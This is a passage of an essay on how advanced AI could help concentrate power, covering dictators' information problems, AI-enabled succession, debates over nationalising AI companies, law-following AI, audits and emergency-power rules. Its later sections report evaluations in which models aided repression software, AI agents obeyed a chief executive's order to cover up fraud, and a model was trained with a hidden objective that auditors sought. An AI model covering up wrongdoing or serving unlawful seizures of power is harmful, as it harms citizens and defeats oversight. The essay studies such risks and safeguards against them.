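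The commentator Seth Herd goes further in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that a loyal and highly capable AI would almost eliminate the ignorance that has made dictatorships so deadly. One of his examples is the "Ryazan miracle", in which a regional party chief promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Herd thinks famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did.

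That ratio seems too high. Even with the highest estimate for China, the famines that began under Stalin in 1932 and Mao in 1959 killed only about three times as many people as Snyder estimates Hitler and Stalin killed deliberately. Counting the people Mao killed deliberately would lower the ratio further. Still, better information could plausibly have saved many of those who starved.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace reply in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make a dictator's view of the world less accurate. AI systems learn from data, and in an autocracy much of the data comes from people who are afraid to tell the truth. AI can also reinforce errors in its data. If old police records wrongly suggest that a minority is dangerous, software trained on them will send more officers to watch that minority. The officers will record more offences, and the new records will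 seem to confirm the old ones. A democracy can make the same mistake, but reporters and opposition politicians are more likely to point it out.

Eddie Yang's *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* supports part of this argument. Yang studied software that decides which Chinese social media posts to censor, and found that it was less accurate where past censorship and repression had been greater. People had stopped writing what they thought, so the software had less to learn from. It did even worse in a crisis, when people suddenly spoke openly. Data from freer countries could improve it, which suggests that a dictator's AI might benefit from what people write freely elsewhere.

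These problems matter most when a government wants to know what people think. Satellites can measure a wheat field without relying on a frightened official, so AI might well have caught the false harvest reports of 1958. It would be much harder to find out whether villagers support the government when they could lose their jobs for saying no.

Friedrich Hayek explained why planners lack information even when nobody lies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much useful knowledge is about a particular place and moment, such as the fact that a ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge rarely write it down, but market prices let others act on it anyway. If a source of tin is lost, tin's price rises and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

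Advanced AI could reduce this problem by collecting data from sensors, phones and shops, or by interviewing millions of people at once. It probably could not eliminate the problem, because people who know the state is listening may hide what they have, as peasants have often hidden grain. Some knowledge also arises only when people are free to try something new.

A ruler must also want to hear the truth. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informants. Their reports described public anger fairly accurately, but the leaders did little about it until crowds were in the streets. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter a ruler only if he asked it to, and that most rulers would not. But he accepts that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers and may well ask their AI to flatter them too. Stalin dismissed criticism of Lysenko, and if an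 AI system had repeated it, he might have concluded that someone had tampered with the system.

### Could a dictatorship last forever?

Totalitarian regimes have been terrible but mostly brief. The Nazis ruled for 12 years, and the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population, ruled for four. In a post for Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or have just been unlucky. If they have been unlucky, a future dictator could learn from their mistakes and last much longer.

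Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are most vulnerable at succession, because each new leader must believe in the system as firmly as the last one did. Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's rule, and Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's. Keeping future leaders ignorant of the outside world might preserve their faith, but a country that does this will fall behind freer rivals. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem and political changes that eliminate those rivals. In a 2008 Econlib post, he also warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one.

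80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains how AI could help dictators with succession. Dictators have tried to prolong their lives, as Kim Il Sung of North Korea did with blood transfusions from young people. If a dictator could give an AI system control of the army and police, he could order it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Engineers could keep many copies of those goals and correct any that changed, much as computers already correct errors in stored data.

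A dictator would find it hard to make an AI system carry out his wishes after his death. He would have to describe them clearly enough to cover centuries of events he could not foresee. He would also have to trust the system with everything while keeping the ability to change its instructions. Anyone else who could change those instructions during his final illness would become the real successor, so the struggle over succession might become a struggle over access to the system.

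The Kims have passed down power twice in 78 years of ruling North Korea, which shows that a family can manage succession without AI. But controlling one poor country is much easier than ruling the world. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarian rule could last indefinitely only if a regime arose, dominated much of the world and then entrenched itself. It considers this unlikely, partly because other countries would try hard to prevent it.

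### Foreign rivals

Foreign armies have removed few dictators, but those few include Hitler and the Khmer Rouge's leader, Pol Pot. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how AI could end this limit on rulers. If AI takes over AI research, progress could speed up so much that the first project to reach that point can decide what happens to everyone else.

A small lead would then matter far more. Today, a country that is six months ahead has better chatbots and somewhat better weapons software. If AI research went five times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's speed. Whether that would be enough to defeat a rival depends on how quickly the leading country could turn better software into factories and weapons.

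Rivals could steal the leading country's models, as Soviet spies stole the design of the American bomb. They could also sabotage its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Making the best chips requires companies in several countries, including the Netherlands and Taiwan, so no government controls the whole process.

Strong foreign rivals can restrain a dictator, but competition with them can also weaken the other limits on his power. An army that fears falling behind has a reason to replace its soldiers with machines before anyone has tested them properly, and this may leave the dictator with a force that never refuses his orders.

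### How likely is rule by a handful of people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives the most detailed recent estimates. The author sees roughly a 23% risk that control of the future falls to a group smaller than 25. That estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

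Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and stop it. If that is right, nationalisation might increase the danger, because a head of government would then control the AI without having to win over a company.

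Older estimates are lower, but they concern different events.

| Source | What would happen | Condition | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan in Econlib | A totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand more | None | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Lasting totalitarian rule begins within roughly a century | None | Below 1% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment | About 23% |

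The last figure is higher partly because a small group could control the future without being totalitarian, and partly because it applies only if two conditions are met. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of meeting both conditions would put the overall chance that they are met and a small group then controls the future at about 9%.

All three estimates rest mainly on judgement, because nobody has observed the events in question. nonplus describes the 23% as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that itself takes gut estimates as inputs. Such a model can make someone's reasoning easier to check, but it can't make the inputs more accurate. Suppose an outcome needs five steps and someone gives each a 75% chance. The overall chance is then about 24%. If each step were 65% likely, the overall chance would be 12%, and at 85% it would be 44%. Few people could say with confidence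 which of these per-step chances was right. 80,000 Hours estimates a 5% chance that a dictator would succeed in entrenching himself if it were possible and he tried, and says that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the numbers. Heads of government, unlike the leaders of AI companies, already command armies and police.

### Could one ruler with obedient AI be good for the world?

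Herd disputes the assumption that rule by one person would be a disaster. He argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers mistreated people mainly because they wanted their labour or land, or feared that rivals would kill them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have neither reason to mistreat people, and making everyone rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing. Herd thinks the ruler would probably become a better person, given honest advice and centuries to reflect. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%.

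Herd does not call this safe. He compares it with a world in which many people have AI that can invent weapons or build stronger AI. He argues that defenders in that world would have to counter every new weapon, and that the most vicious users would have an advantage because they would strike first. He would prefer that nobody build such systems until people have better plans.

He has very little evidence that security would improve anyone, which is a serious problem for his argument. No ruler has ever been as secure as the one he imagines, which is also why he gives little weight to the historical record of tyranny. One reader called the argument wishful thinking and objected that a decent person does not hurt others even when there is something to gain, so rulers who tortured people for a modest profit had already shown that they were not decent.

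Leopold II of Belgium is a difficult case for Herd. At home, he had to work with an elected parliament, and Belgians lived under the rule of law. In the Congo, which he owned personally, his agents used forced labour to collect rubber, and millions of people died. Herd blames the demand for rubber, which a superintelligence would make unnecessary. But Leopold was already very rich, and he treated people worst where they had no power over him.

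Wealth did not make Saparmurat Niyazov generous either. He ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, with income from its natural gas and little organised opposition at home. Yet in 2005 he reportedly ordered the closure of hospitals outside the capital. Herd could fairly reply that Niyazov never felt safe, since he had survived an apparent assassination attempt in 2002.

Herd acknowledges that a well-meaning ruler might still make a terrible mistake and never correct it. Soviet genetics recovered only after the party removed Khrushchev, and nobody could remove a ruler whose soldiers and police were all obedient machines. Herd also accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, so the winner would probably be worse than the average person. He estimates a 1–10% chance that the people most likely to gain control would produce a truly horrible future, and everyone else would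 bear that risk without having agreed to it.

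## Which institutions would make a government safer with advanced AI?

### Who should control it?

Many people who distrust governments would leave advanced AI with private companies. Adam Thierer makes their case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. When Thierer wrote the paper in June, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

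Thierer expects companies under government control to compete for officials' favour instead of for customers. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the board, but Kahn decided it protected airlines so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. Thierer also fears censorship, because a government with a stake in an AI company could pressure the company over its models' output. Hitler's use of the radio system he inherited suggests this fear is reasonable. But private ownership didn't protect Anthropic when the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, so keeping AI companies private would not stop a government from coercing them.

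The journalist Spencer Ackerman reaches the opposite conclusion in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich people should not control. He attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to do any smaller harm. That seems unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make lesser harms legal. He has a better point when he says the public cannot see inside the companies well enough to judge their warnings.

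Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes running the companies' product development like a national laboratory, under congressional oversight. But public ownership does not guarantee public oversight. The government owned the Hanford plutonium plant, and people living nearby waited more than forty years to learn what it had released.

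Forethought prefers a government-led project because democracies have at least some practice at controlling political power. If a company got so far ahead that it could rule the world, its chief executive or, at best, its largest shareholders would control the AI. A government would probably seize such a company anyway, in a hurry and without consulting its allies. Forethought would like several democracies to share the project, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It would also like their agreement to be temporary, so that they would have to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years.

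Forethought holds these views weakly, and its report on coups partly conflicts with them. In that report, Forethought advises against a single central project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. With only one project, nobody outside it would know enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the whole government would depend on one supplier.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wants nobody to have a monopoly on intelligence. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he attributes America's survival to its checks and balances rather than the quality of its presidents. He doubts that a period of central control would lead to a decentralised future, since revolutions that concentrate power often end in authoritarian rule. But spreading AI that can design weapons also spreads the danger. As a compromise, Forethought proposes different access for different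 abilities. Most people could use AI for strategic advice, defenders of important computer systems would get hacking abilities first, and only a few people could use AI to design weapons, while several public bodies watched them.

Ownership therefore seems to matter less than how many independent people can see what the AI is doing and stop it.

### Should AI make the decisions itself?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should stay in control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters often compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

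Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

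Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it carry out tasks such as designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

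Governing and doing a task are hard to separate inside a government. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm only scored application forms, but a high score could send an investigator to someone's home. If an officer spends 20 seconds approving each target that software recommends, the software is making most of the decision. All these executives say in public that people should remain in charge, but they say much less about which people, or how anyone else could restrain those people.

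### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Few of the clerks and train drivers assigned to the Nazi deportations refused to do the work. AI agents may replace such people, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in sensitive government jobs be built to refuse illegal orders. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A human official who breaks the law risks prison or a lawsuit, but an AI henchman would have no reason to obey the law except to keep its boss out of trouble.

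In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden. If the warden were an AI, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the staff believed the note, and the state may be immune.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress should fund government AI only if tests have shown that it obeys the law. The article leaves several questions open, including which laws the AI must follow and whether such a requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. The second question is crucial because a president who can tell the AI what the law means could have it treat an illegal order as legal.

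The law can also be unjust. An AI that followed the law would have helped the American army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a removal the Supreme Court upheld. O'Keefe and colleagues still prefer law to a company's own ethics as the main limit on AI, because elected legislatures make laws and courts interpret them.

Anyone who can retrain an AI model could remove its safeguards. Forethought suggests dividing the training among separate teams so that no single person controls all of it. Engineers could also store a digital fingerprint of the approved model in several places to reveal any later change.

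Current models refuse some abuses, but not reliably. Hall tested five leading models on 138 authoritarian scenarios in March 2026 for *The Dictatorship Eval*. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, such as one to identify protest organisers by their faces. Grok complied with half of them and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When Hall asked for routine changes to software plainly meant for repression, all five models complied almost every time. ChatGPT, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. This result is more worrying because an official is more likely to give an AI system a small technical job than to ask it openly for help with repression.

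Anthropic has since started using the test to train and evaluate Claude, according to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, and a later model did better on it. But a model can improve on a test it was trained for without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

Other tests also found frequent compliance. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to help users take power from others. The models refused 13.8% of the time when one person would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. Many such requests are legitimate, like asking for help getting the boss's job, so a low refusal rate is not always a fault. Compliance is harder to excuse in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), where a company's chief executive told AI agents to cover up fraud and violence. The agents obeyed in most of the experiments, although two Claude models always refused.

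*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found that every model sometimes broke the laws of war. How often a model refused military requests poorly predicted how lawfully it behaved when it took part.

### Access for the legislature and the courts

Government lawyers kept evidence from the judges who upheld the removal of Japanese Americans during World War II. Legislators and judges would be harder to mislead if they had their own access to the government's AI systems and to records of the orders officials gave those systems. They could use AI to search millions of these records for illegal orders. Forethought recommends that several representatives from every major party have access, because a governing party may protect its own leader.

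The executive can weaken legislative oversight by withholding records as secret. In a recent test of such oversight, Senate staff spent years examining more than six million pages of files on the CIA's torture of prisoners, and published a summary in 2014. CIA employees improperly searched the staff's computers during the investigation, and the agency's director apologised. The summary gave the public much of the truth, but only years after the torture had ended. AI could make reading the files much faster, but it would not help with files that an agency refused to hand over.

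### Independent inspection

Saddam Hussein suspected that his nuclear scientists were misleading him, but he had nobody who could audit their work. An AI inspector needs to do more than ask the model questions. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not.

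An organisation can easily undermine an inspector it can choose or dismiss. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each AI company picks its own auditor. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September 2025, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. An AI inspectorate would be more independent if its head had a fixed term and the president alone could not remove him. It would also need the power to shut a system down, as the German court did with the reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich.

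### Protected whistleblowers

Mao purged Peng Dehuai for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and other officials kept reporting record harvests. Whistleblower laws are meant to prevent such silence by giving employees a safe way to report abuses to someone outside their chain of command, and by punishing managers who retaliate.

Reports from insiders can get abuses punished even in an army at war. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, an American soldier in Iraq, gave investigators photographs of guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Courts convicted 11 soldiers. But the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, publicly named Darby, and threats made it unsafe for his family to return to their home town.

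A government can disable this safeguard by exposing whistleblowers, prosecuting them for revealing secrets, or replacing them with AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar warned that AI might replace the officials who would have opposed a president's seizure of power, and have no good way to report wrongdoing itself. Forethought recommends configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. False alarms could make officials ignore the alerts, and a government might use the same feature to make AI inform on ordinary citizens. Limiting the alerts to serious abuses of public power and sending them to a court would be safer.

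### Published rules for legitimate use

People flagged by China's IJOP system cannot find out what it is allowed to do, so they cannot show that officials have broken its rules. Publishing the rules would let outsiders check whether officials follow them. Because AI companies had published their principles, Hall could say that their models violated them.

Forethought suggests that AI should never serve a party's interests, that the army should get its AI from more than one developer, and that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could need approval from several senior officers, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

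Forethought hoped that rules in a supplier's contract would be hard to remove because a government cannot change the contract on its own. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic weakens that argument. A law that binds every supplier would be harder to get around than one company's contract, although a new legislative majority could repeal it.

### Limits on emergency powers

Roosevelt's wartime order kept Japanese Americans out of their West Coast homes for about three years. Some constitutions are designed to make emergencies end by default. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and a second extension needs 60% of its members. In the United States, by contrast, the president can veto a resolution to end an emergency, as Trump did in 2019, so Congress usually needs two thirds of both houses to stop one.

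South Korea tested such a limit in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past them, some by climbing fences, and the 190 of 300 members who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required Yoon to comply, and he did so about six hours after his declaration. The rule worked partly because many soldiers were reluctant to use force. If machines that obeyed every order had guarded the building, the lawmakers might never have reached the chamber.

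### An order to detain the opposition

Suppose a president who expects to lose an election orders the army's AI system to detain 200 politicians, judges and reporters overnight. The system controls drones and robots that can find and hold people.

Robots run by a law-following system would refuse to arrest civilians if the army had no legal authority to do so. The president might then declare an emergency and have his lawyers write a memo saying the arrests are legal. If the designers told the system to accept the president's view of the law, the robots would make the arrests. If the system required a judge's order, the president would have to find a judge willing to sign one.

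The published rules might also require two senior officers to approve the operation. The president could dismiss officers until he found two who agreed, but this would take time, and the officers he dismissed would know why. Meanwhile, a legislative committee and a court would see the refused order in their records and could warn the people on the list.

The president might next tell engineers to install a version of the AI that obeys only him. One of them could report the order. Inspectors would see that the new version did not match the approved fingerprint, but an alert the next morning would come too late to prevent the arrests. Preventing them would require robots that cannot run a version the inspectors have not approved.

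The wording of an emergency law could decide whether a president can keep emergency powers by detaining lawmakers. Imagine a parliament of 300 members, 140 of whom support the president. If his opponents need 151 votes to end the emergency, they have 160, and he can stop them by detaining ten members. If he needs 151 votes to continue it, he is 11 short and detaining opponents doesn't help, so this rule removes one reason to arrest them.

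Having several safeguards helps only if they can fail separately. As an invented example, suppose a government has five safeguards, each with a 40% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail about 1% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that the president has disabled all five by putting loyal people in charge of them, the chance that all five fail rises to about 11%. This is why different bodies should appoint the judges, inspectors and officers.

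### Constitutions that did not hold

A sceptic can object that institutions survive only where someone can make rulers obey them, and that none of these arrangements gives anyone that power. The Soviet constitution of December 1936 guaranteed free speech, a free press and independent judges. It also forbade arrests without a court's decision or a prosecutor's approval. The next summer, the secret police began mass arrests with quotas for each region. Panels of three officials, usually including a prosecutor, sentenced people in their absence. In 1937 and 1938 the state shot nearly 700,000 people, including Nikolai Bukharin, who had helped to write the constitution. The party controlled every court and newspaper, so nobody could enforce those guarantees against it.

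Weimar Germany is a harder case because its checks had worked for years. Article 48 of its constitution let the president rule by decree in an emergency, and parliament could cancel any decree by a simple majority. But the president could also dissolve parliament. In July 1930, parliament cancelled a budget that President Paul von Hindenburg had imposed by decree. He dissolved parliament and imposed a new version, and the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in the election that followed. In 1932 Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees, while parliament passed only five laws.

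Hitler became chancellor legally. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire destroyed the parliament chamber, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended free speech and let the police hold people without trial. The decree had no end date and stayed in force until the regime fell. On 23 March, with armed Nazis in the building, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws that broke the constitution.

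The vote was 444 to 94. The police had arrested or driven into hiding all 81 Communist members and some of the Social Democrats. But the act would have passed even if every absent member had come and voted no, because 444 was more than two thirds of all 647 members. Conservative and Catholic parties supplied the votes that Hitler lacked, some out of fear and some in the hope of influencing him. The act was due to expire in April 1937, but by then Hitler had filled parliament with his supporters, who renewed it.

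An AI system that followed German law in April 1933 would have helped the police hold people without trial. Forethought accepts part of this objection, because it designed its safeguards for democracies. In an autocracy where the ruling party can rewrite any law and choose every judge, law-following AI would mostly serve the party.

### How much difference can design make?

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that Hitler, unlike Stalin, had to overcome real restraints, and that poor design made this easier. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to take over Prussia, which contained about three fifths of Germany's people and had its largest police force. Prussia's elected government sued, but the court let Papen keep most of his control. In January 1933 Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's ministers, took over that police force. If Prussia had kept its own police, the Nazis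 would have found it harder to arrest their opponents so quickly.

South Korea's experience also supports this reply. Its parliament can end an emergency by majority vote, as Germany's could, but its president has had no power to dissolve parliament since 1987. Yoon could not respond to the vote by dissolving parliament, as Hindenburg had in 1930. One comparison cannot prove that this rule made the difference, because South Korea was also a rich country where many people remembered and hated military rule. In Germany, more than half of voters in July 1932 chose the Nazis or the Communists, both of whom wanted to end the republic.

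Better rules might only have delayed the Nazis, but a delay could have mattered a great deal because their share of the vote had already fallen from 37% to 33% by November 1932. Forethought similarly argues that many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity appeared, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts.

Software could make some rules harder to ignore. Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with locks that stop anyone from arming them without a code. But those locks protect the president's control over military officers. Safeguards against a coup with AI must also restrain the president, who has authority over many of the people who would install them. The safeguards would be much easier to install while armies still depend on soldiers who can refuse an order, and before any president has a reason to want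 them removed.
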